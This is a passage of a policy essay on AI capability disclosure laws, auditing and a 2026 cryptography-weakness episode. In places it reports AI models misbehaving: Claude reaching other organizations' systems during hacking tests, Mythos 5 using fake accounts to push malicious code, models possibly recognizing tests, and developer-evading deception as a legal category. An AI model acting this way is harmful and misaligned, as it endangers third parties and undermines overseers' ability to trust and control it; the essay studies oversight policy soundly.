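NIST, the obvious body to settle the matter, published one short statement late on Thursday. It said it was confident in the post-quantum standards but named no vulnerable algorithm, and according to Soghoian the statement did not seem to address the secret discoveries. Soghoian understood that the people who knew the details had promised to keep them secret and might lose access to further information if they spoke. Much of the public technical guidance therefore came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. Nobody without classified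 access could tell whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses.

### The markets

Bitcoin uses elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorized a payment. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Bitcoin's price closed near $59,600 on Tuesday and fell below $51,000 on Thursday, its lowest since August 2024. By Saturday afternoon it was near $43,200, about 28% below Tuesday's close.

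MarketWatch's *Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps after Big Tech warns* (2026) also reported that, before trading opened on Thursday, shares in Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, both security companies, rose 11% and 10%, and shares in Strategy, which holds a large amount of bitcoin, fell more than 17%.

Mawson (2026), in *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption*, cites other bad news for bitcoin besides the warnings: a $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance in October, uncertainty about American regulation and expectations of tighter monetary policy. These explain a long decline better than a sudden fall in the days after an encryption warning, but they may have made investors quicker to sell. The warnings probably caused much of the week's drop, though nobody can say exactly how much.

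### The companies identify themselves

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to weaknesses that their researchers had found separately while testing unreleased models. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". They also said the discoveries were unrelated to the lattice papers. They had tightened security around their most capable models and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

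The White House promoted the statement, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, issued another. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe this as an attempt to avoid repeating the week's "chaotic rollout". An American official told them that nobody was draining bank accounts and people did not need to hoard food.

Bitcoin rose about 3% within three minutes of the companies' statement but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The statement did not settle whether the mathematics bitcoin relies on was at risk. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that outsiders still could not tell whether the discoveries had weakened some assumptions behind an algorithm or broken it completely.

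### What caused the confusion

On the same day, the agencies withheld the companies' names, withheld the algorithm and published two messages that seemed to conflict, so the effects of these choices cannot be fully separated. But the experts focused mostly on the algorithm, and they kept guessing about it after the Financial Times had identified the companies. Most of the same speculation would therefore probably have followed even if the agencies had named Anthropic and OpenAI on Wednesday without giving more detail.

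Anonymity made it harder to distinguish the secret discoveries from Monday's papers. But naming Anthropic without further explanation might have added to the confusion, because readers would have connected the warning to the research the company had just published. One sentence saying that the discoveries and the papers were unrelated would have solved the problem without identifying anyone. An office that publishes anonymous reports could also number them, so that people can tell which discovery a later statement is about.

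The companies seem to have gained little from a few days of anonymity. They had known about the weaknesses before Wednesday and could have improved their security then. Identifying themselves also helped customers and officials, who could now ask about the safeguards on particular models. The government had known the companies' names all along, so we can't judge from this episode how well anonymity towards the government would work.

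The two companies withheld the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot tell whether the public waited days or months for the warning, or whether the delay was reasonable. In this case, a legal deadline for publication would have mattered more than a rule about anonymity.

### What planners could do anyway

Organizations could still act on the warnings. The NCSC joined the American agencies in advising them to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which they needed to make anyway because of quantum computers. They could list where they used older encryption, buy equipment that supported the new standards, and start with systems holding data that must stay secret for decades. The NSA suggested that larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, might serve as a stopgap where an immediate upgrade was impossible. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant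 encryption* (Otto, 2026) stresses "crypto-agility", or building systems so that engineers can replace an algorithm without redesigning everything.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. A June executive order gave federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest.

However, planners could not rank their systems by exposure to the new weaknesses. Suppose a bank has 1,000 systems, half using RSA and half using elliptic curves, and can upgrade ten a week. If the bank knows that the weaknesses affect only elliptic curves, it can secure every affected system in 50 weeks. If it does not know this and upgrades in random order, about 250 affected systems will still be vulnerable at that point, and the last may remain vulnerable for almost two years. The average affected system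 stays exposed for about 50 weeks instead of 25.

Withholding the algorithm's name may still have been right. Naming it could have shown attackers where to search, and the bank's delay matters less if an attack is years away. But hurrying could also hurt the bank. Soghoian warns that a rushed upgrade costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline.

### Findings without a stated capability

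Anthropic and OpenAI reported that researchers had used unreleased models to find weaknesses. They did not say how much expert help the models had needed, how many attempts had failed, what the work had cost, or whether earlier models could have done it, so readers had to infer what the models could do from what researchers had achieved with them. The three agencies came a little closer to describing a capability when they wrote that frontier models could solve previously unsolved mathematical problems, with implications for cryptography. But that description covers everything from a model that gives a leading cryptographer a useful idea to one that finds new attacks by itself overnight.

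A proper capability report could have distinguished between these without naming a company or an algorithm. For example, it might have stated that two developers had models that could find unknown weaknesses in widely used cryptography, given several weeks of work with a specialist. Planners could expect further discoveries to come slowly if the work needed a rare specialist, but should expect many more if a model could do it alone for a few thousand dollars. In the second case, a bank would have much more reason to prepare to replace its algorithms repeatedly rather than once.

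## What laws and bills require

None of the main AI laws in force in December 2026 requires a developer to report a specific ability when the developer first observes it. The US once had a rule that came close, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It covered companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These companies had to keep the government informed about their training plans, who held the finished model, how they protected it, and the results of their safety tests. Until the government issued testing guidance, they had to include the results of any tests of whether the model could help people make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real events or copy itself.

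Because the order covered models still in training, a company that saw an unreleased model pass one of these tests had to tell the government. It did not have to tell the public, and the order set no deadline for reporting each result. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports, which would have let a company wait up to three months to report a finding. The department never finished that rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, the new administration focused on beating China and removing rules it considered burdensome, while the states kept passing AI laws.

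### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes their thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

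Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This is the most relevant duty for unreleased models. The state could learn from a summary, for example, that an unreleased model was able to attack power grids. But the law does not specify what a summary must contain, so the developer need not describe the ability, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through records requests. The summaries would not normally cover an advance in mathematics or medicine. A rich laboratory that used its models only internally and sold nothing would not have to send summaries, because its revenue would be too low for it to count as a large developer.

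SB 53 sets a firmer deadline for incidents, which developers must report within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. A test result does not count as an incident, and the theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone is hurt or killed. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary that combines the incident reports and omits company names.

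SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can stay silent about a dangerous ability between reports, but it could break the law by denying that the ability exists. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53. In December 2025, Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace its text with SB 53's. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's on most points, including the summaries about internal use. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, sends the reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and allows fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline does not help with new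 capabilities, because much the same events trigger reporting in both states.

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI bill, which Global Relay's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes as the strongest American framework so far. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November, California officials made proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. A monitor working in the laboratory might notice a new ability well before the next quarterly summary.

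### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In practice, the requirement depends mostly on computing power, because the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. A company can usually tell from its training plan that it will reach that level, so it may give notice before anyone knows what the model can do.

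The EU's 2025 code of practice adds detail to the Act. It is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model's capabilities, risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. They must update the report if they have reason to think their argument for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because new tools have made the model more capable. This requirement could cover abilities that users discover after release, which California's law does not clearly cover.

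The code also requires each signatory to estimate, in its safety framework, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. Such a forecast can give more warning than any report of an observed ability, but it can also be wrong. OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that developers may not be very good at forecasting capabilities.

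Signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. As in California, seeing a model pass a test for a dangerous capability does not trigger that deadline.

It is unclear whether European law covers a model that the company never sells. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to one of the explanatory passages at its beginning, a developer's duties also do not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights, but models posing systemic risk, the Act's term for the most powerful ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties. A lawyer could argue either way about Anthropic's Model 2, which the company used to write code and generate data that may well have contributed to products on sale in Europe. Since August 2026, the Commission has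 been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Britain, China and South Korea

No British statute requires developers to report a capability, so Britain relies on their cooperation. For example, its AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it access.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launching a public service that could influence public opinion. The rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not require a Chinese developer to report a dangerous capability it found in an internal model.

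South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and submit the results to the science ministry. Those results could include a new capability, but, as in California, discovering one does not trigger a reporting deadline.

### The Moran bill

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a US House bill from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, is the proposal closest to Kokotajlo and Ball's idea. It would give a developer seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable activity has occurred. Reportable activities include capabilities as well as incidents.

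The phrase "dangerous capabilities" comes from Moran's press release, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. The bill does not define it, but lists three kinds of capability:

- Hacking: capabilities that could materially help with cyberattacks, or speed them up, if the targets are critical infrastructure, industrial systems, important software or digital systems that many people rely on.
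- AI research: evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate the development of advanced AI.
- Weapons: capabilities that could materially help people to develop, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, if those people would otherwise lack such capabilities.

Hacking and weapons capabilities count only if their scale, speed or sophistication could seriously endanger national security or public safety. AI research counts only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that the development could have serious implications for either. The Secretary could add other capabilities related to serious harm. Mass automation of office work or a much better battery would probably not qualify.

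Read literally, the phrase "when unprompted" in the AI research clause would exclude a model that could do all of a company's research as soon as someone told it to. This is a gap because engineers normally start AI agents on research by giving them instructions. If the drafters meant that the model needs no step-by-step guidance, they should write that instead.

The hacking clause is broad by comparison, because it covers capabilities that "could" help with attacks that "could" pose serious risks. The capabilities need not be new, so the clause would probably cover most frontier models released after Mythos Preview. The Commerce Department would have to decide whether a developer must report every new version or only a clear improvement on what it has already reported.

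The bill covers only models that the Secretary has designated, but it does not require them to be on sale. The Secretary would set "capability or other thresholds" for designation within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The wording could mean either that every model above a threshold is covered automatically or that the Secretary must designate each one. Automatic coverage would include secret models from the start. If the Secretary had to designate each model, the department would first have to know that it existed, which is part of what the reports are supposed to reveal.

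The developer would have to describe the capability, its possible implications for security or safety, and the date or approximate period of its discovery. Under this bill, the government would at least have known when Anthropic and OpenAI made the cryptography discoveries that they withheld from the public. A developer could report before it had all the facts and add more later. However, the bill does not require developers to test their models, so a company that had not looked for a capability would have nothing to report.

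The Secretary would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders of a report that described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and 30 days for any other report. The ten are the Speaker of the House, the Senate majority leader, the two minority leaders and six committee chairs. When one party controls both chambers, eight of the ten are from that party.

The public would receive nothing under Moran's bill, which exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests and does not require even an anonymous summary. The bill would therefore do little to address Kokotajlo and Ball's worry about concentrated power.

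The bill does more to reassure companies. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in court, and no government could use it to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. But officials could still use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. If the Commerce Department wanted to restrict a model, as it did with Anthropic's in June, it might well rely on this exception, so the bill would do little to reassure a developer that feared a repeat.

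Some examples from 2026 show what the bill would have changed. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February. If they already knew how good it was at hacking, the bill would have required a report by 3 March, five weeks before the public announcement. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra within a day of forming them, so a seven-day deadline would not have sped up the announcement. The bill would not have required a report on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

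*Bill Texts* (2026), from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, lists the Moran bill as H.R. 9477. Moran introduced it on 25 June without a cosponsor, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Other federal proposals

Most of the other bills would inform the government about capabilities through frameworks, audits or tests instead of short notices.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July, would require large developers to assess whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to review the results before deciding whether to release the model or use it internally. Developers would therefore have to look for dangerous abilities in unreleased models, which the Moran bill does not require. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft that Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier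 AI Goes Federal* attributes to Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers.

Finding such an ability would still not count as a "critical safety incident" under the July text. The four kinds of incident are theft of or tampering with the model's parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, points out that only one of these requires actual harm. It also notes that the sponsors cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. Like SB 53, the July text could miss a secretive laboratory, because a developer counts as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on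 AI and earned more than $50 million over three years.

According to Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version would have let the Secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk and barred any other federal restriction on those grounds. This limit might have made companies less afraid to volunteer bad news. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in September. In November, Trahan released a revision that would let states pass stronger laws and add self-improving AI as a category of catastrophic risk. That category matters for disclosure because a developer would have to look for self-improvement before it could report it.

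In December, two more bills went further, as *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. They could observe a new capability without waiting for the company to report it. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve, and to do so it would have to track their capabilities. However, most of the act would take effect only 18 months after passage. The best score on Epoch AI's index has recently risen by 14 points a year. At that rate, it would rise by about 21 points in those 18 months, roughly four times the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

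Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, are proposing the SAFE AI Act. They first published an outline, which Jacobs's office announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outline included incident reporting. The full text is still a discussion draft.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues write that the act would require a licence for each advanced model before release and that independent organizations would assess the models. The government would presumably learn about capabilities when a developer applied. A developer might never apply for a model it didn't intend to release, so the SAFE AI Act's tests before internal deployment would do more to reveal a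 model like Model 2.

Two other proposals concern disclosure more directly. One is a transparency bill from Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Katie Britt, a Republican. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, would enforce it. The FTC has long checked whether companies' public statements are true, but it is less well placed to judge whether a secret test result is important and would probably need CAISI's help.

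In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that had asked for the White House's testing framework, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to build new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that this would give Washington a closer view of AI's role in that work. The rule would avoid the problem with "when unprompted" because it would cover what AI does for a company regardless of who gave the instructions. However, it would reveal an ability only once the company was using it, and it would not cover hacking or biology unless they were part of AI research.

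*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### One model under four sets of rules

The rules differ a lot when applied to the earlier example, in which a testing team confirms a new hacking ability on 13 March and the company releases the model on 1 May. The table assumes that the model exceeds every computing threshold, that the company is large and has signed the EU's code, and that Moran's bill is law and covers the model.

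| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act from 2027 | EU, AI Act and code | Moran bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Much the same | Developers of general-purpose models, with the strictest duties above 10^25 operations | Developers of models that Commerce designates |
| Trigger | Release, an incident, or the date for an internal-use summary | The same | Computing power, release or a serious incident | Knowing or reasonably believing that a listed capability or incident exists |
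| Deadline | Release day; 15 days for incidents; every three months for summaries | The same, but 72 hours for incidents | Two weeks for computing power; usually release day for the model report; 2 to 15 days for incidents | 7 days, or sooner if the danger is imminent |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, and the public on release | Office in the Department of Financial Services, and the public on release | The Commission's AI Office | Secretary of Commerce, then ten congressional leaders |
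| Content | Risk assessments and facts about incidents | Much the same | Capabilities, risks and safeguards in detail | The capability, its implications and when the developer found it |
| Publication | Framework, release report and yearly incident summary | Similar | Summaries where they help to reduce risk | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $2 million per violation, for each day it continues |
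| First report likely to describe the example's ability | 1 May | 1 May | 1 May, or up to 15 business days later | 20 March |

The Moran bill would give the government 42 days' warning before the release, counting from the testing team's confirmation. Congressional leaders would hear by 19 April. The other three would usually give no warning. California's quarterly summary might not help. If the company sent its summaries at the end of each quarter, the committee's 10 April decision would first appear in the June summary.

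The penalties also differ. Under the Moran bill, the developer could be fined up to $84 million if it reported only on release day, 42 days after the deadline.

### Compelled speech

Companies could challenge a disclosure law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told officials to look for state AI laws that might compel disclosures unconstitutionally, and created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

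Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require sellers to state plain facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertisements, as long as the rule was justified and not too burdensome.

Courts are less tolerant of laws that require a company to give opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a rule that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The court applied the First Amendment even though those assessments were confidential.

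A capability report would be easier to defend if it kept to test results. "The model took over a simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts" is a fact, but a company could object to having to predict that "the model could cause a catastrophe." SB 53's risk summaries and the Moran bill's statement of security implications both involve such judgements. Even so, they concern a product's technical abilities, whereas the courts' main concern in both California cases was what people may say online. A threshold for persuasion would be the most open to legal challenge, because a report on how well a model changes people's political views comes much closer to that concern.

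Unreleased models raise a further problem because *Zauderer* was about advertising, and companies do not advertise models they don't plan to release. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that made drug companies report information about their prices to the state. That decision shows that the more tolerant approach can extend beyond advertisements, but it involved drugs the companies were selling.

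*Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011) may be a better precedent. An investment firm objected to giving regulators confidential reports of its holdings, and the federal appeals court in Washington rejected its claim, partly because the regulator was the only audience. A confidential report to the Commerce Department is similar. The ruling also offers a legal argument for Kokotajlo and Ball's suggestion that CAISI make the public announcement, since the developer would give facts to an agency, which would then address the public in its own words. Courts might not always accept this arrangement, because California also collected the reports in *X Corp.* before publishing them, but it looks safer than making a company announce a secret model itself.

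### Trade secrets

The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, and trade secrets can be property. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned test data that a company had given to regulators to sell pesticides. The Supreme Court held that disclosing the data could be a taking if the government had promised to keep it secret, but not if the company had submitted it knowing that the law allowed disclosure. A capability law should therefore specify from the start what the government will publish and when, rather than promise complete secrecy and change the policy later.

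A court can strike down a disclosure law even if companies had advance notice of it. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), another appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies give the state the ingredients of each brand, which the state could then publish. The companies knew the rule in advance, but they could keep their recipes secret only by leaving the state's market.

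An ingredient list is more like a description of a model's training than a test score. A separate California law does require developers to publish a summary of their training data, and it has survived an early challenge from the AI company xAI. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown which trade secrets it would lose. A developer would probably find it even harder to identify a trade secret in a notice that gave only the kind of ability, the score and the test conditions.

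## How anyone would know that a report is missing

A law that requires developers to report only the capabilities they observe gives them a reason not to look. A company that expects an unwelcome result can skip the test, run it with too few attempts or poor tools, or call the result inconclusive. None of these would clearly violate such a law.

### What silence costs

Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model has a reportable ability. Thorough tests would cost an extra $2 million. Filing a report would cost $10 million in extra security, unwelcome attention and help to rivals. The penalty for hiding a result is $50 million, and the company puts the chance of being caught at 10%.

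Once the company has seen the ability, hiding it carries an expected penalty of 0.1 × $50 million = $5 million, which is less than the cost of reporting. On these numbers, the company has a financial reason to report only if

chance of discovery × penalty > cost of reporting,

which requires a chance of discovery above 20%.

Not testing at all is even cheaper for the company, which then has nothing to report and breaks no rule. A weak test, which costs $500,000 and finds the ability only one time in five, is nearly as cheap. The table shows the expected cost of each choice. The second column adds a duty to test properly, with the same $50 million penalty and an assumed 60% chance that someone notices a skipped test and 20% chance that someone notices a weak one. The third adds audits that raise the chance of discovering a hidden result from 10% to 30%.

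| Company's choice | Duty to report only | With a duty to test | With a duty to test and audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test well and report | $7m | $7m | $7m |
| Test well and hide the result | $4.5m | $4.5m | $9.5m |
| Test weakly and report anything found | $1.5m | $11.5m | $11.5m |
| Do not test | $0 | $30m | $30m |

Under a duty to test, a company that doesn't test breaks the law whether or not its model has the ability. The duty doesn't stop a company from testing well and hiding the result, so the law also needs a way to find hidden results. Lowering the cost of reporting would help too. If confidentiality and protection from lawsuits cut that cost to $4 million, reporting would be the cheapest choice in the second column, even without audits.

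These figures are invented, and companies have other reasons to test their models thoroughly. But the size of the penalty matters, because California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not outweigh a $10 million cost of reporting even if discovery were certain.

### Ways to check

| Check | What it can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who speak up | Deliberate hiding, including decisions that nobody wrote down | Abilities that nobody noticed, or that only a small and loyal team knows about |
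| Stored test results and logs | Skipped tests, slow decisions and overlooked evidence | Work outside the recorded systems, and forged records |
| Outside auditors | Weak tests and poor reasoning | Models and records that the company does not show them |
| Government tests of internal models | The ability itself, whatever the company concluded | Models the government does not know about, and abilities that need months of expert help |
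| Comparison on release day | An ability that the released model has and no report mentioned | Models the company never releases |

The easiest check is to compare what customers find on release day with the notices on file. If customers find on 1 May that a new model can break into small companies' networks, and the receiving office has no notice of this, the office can ask for the test records. There may be an innocent explanation, such as someone finding a better prompt that week. For models that stay inside the company, the office could instead use the date on which most employees got access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes this date as one of the most useful in METR's study of Anthropic, because it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

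Stored records can also reveal incidents the company itself missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases but missed some of the relevant ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and then found a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It could find the January incident seven months later only because it had kept the transcripts, and it might not have looked again so soon if it hadn't been preparing for an outside review. A disclosure law could require developers to keep test records and logs for several years.

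Government testers do not have to rely on a company's account of its model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic agreed that it was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. A second interpretation would be valuable when a company decides a result is not worth reporting.

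### Whistleblowers

Kokotajlo and Ball wanted the law to protect employees who report extreme risks as well as those who report violations. Existing law does this only in part.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The act does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper, or an engineer outside safety work who is the first to see a new capability.

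Failing to report a capability may not break any law. An employee who knew that a secret model could help make a biological weapon might still qualify under the danger test, though the company could argue that a well-guarded model poses no specific danger. An employee who knew that a secret model could replace most accountants would almost certainly not qualify. However, SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so if a company promised in its framework to disclose new capabilities, breaking that promise would violate the act.

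Other laws leave similar gaps. New York's labour law covers all employees, but only if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a 2025 bill, would protect American workers who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, but not those who report a harmless ability. American trade secret law gives immunity to people who confidentially tell officials about a suspected violation, so it offers little protection to someone who reports a secret that is legal.

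A disclosure law would close much of this gap without a separate whistleblower clause. If failing to report were illegal, California's general labour law would protect any employee in the state who told the authorities about it, whatever their job.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Auditors can check a developer's reasoning as well as its honesty. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report about models acting against their developer's intentions. They saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and METR did not change the review's conclusions in response to the company's comments.

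Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its July models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training, which aims to make models act as their developers intend. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

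A model that is safe mainly because it can't do much harm may become dangerous as soon as it gains the wrong ability. The developer's capability tests then matter more than anything else in the report, and if a capability report is missing, readers could miss the change that made the model dangerous. Even a published report can mislead. Because of the withheld examples, someone who read only the public version would have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring, even if every sentence in it was true. A public capability report could mislead in the same way, so an auditor should read the full version and state whether the missing parts would change a reader's conclusion.

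METR had far more access for its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, it received scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and it interviewed researchers. It neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. The public risk report had described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

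A yes-or-no report is not much use when the estimate is close to the threshold. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If the threshold were two, an honest company could have concluded either that it had crossed it or that it hadn't, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting could have chosen an assumption that kept the estimate below two. Developers should have to publish the estimate and its range.

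Outsiders could not check most of this. METR could tell readers where Anthropic's redactions mattered but could not show them the evidence, which Anthropic said could help other developers speed up.

An auditor who sees only the developer's document can find errors but may not know what is missing. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but it relied partly on its own tests of the model and would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone.

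Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. People with this access could learn of an unannounced model without having to ask the right question first.

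*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff and had no authority that the company could not revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. The criticism about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

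### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
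2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The first layer covers training, so it should apply to models the public has never heard of. But the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

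The accord had no deadlines until Thursday 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The deadlines are voluntary, as is the accord, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

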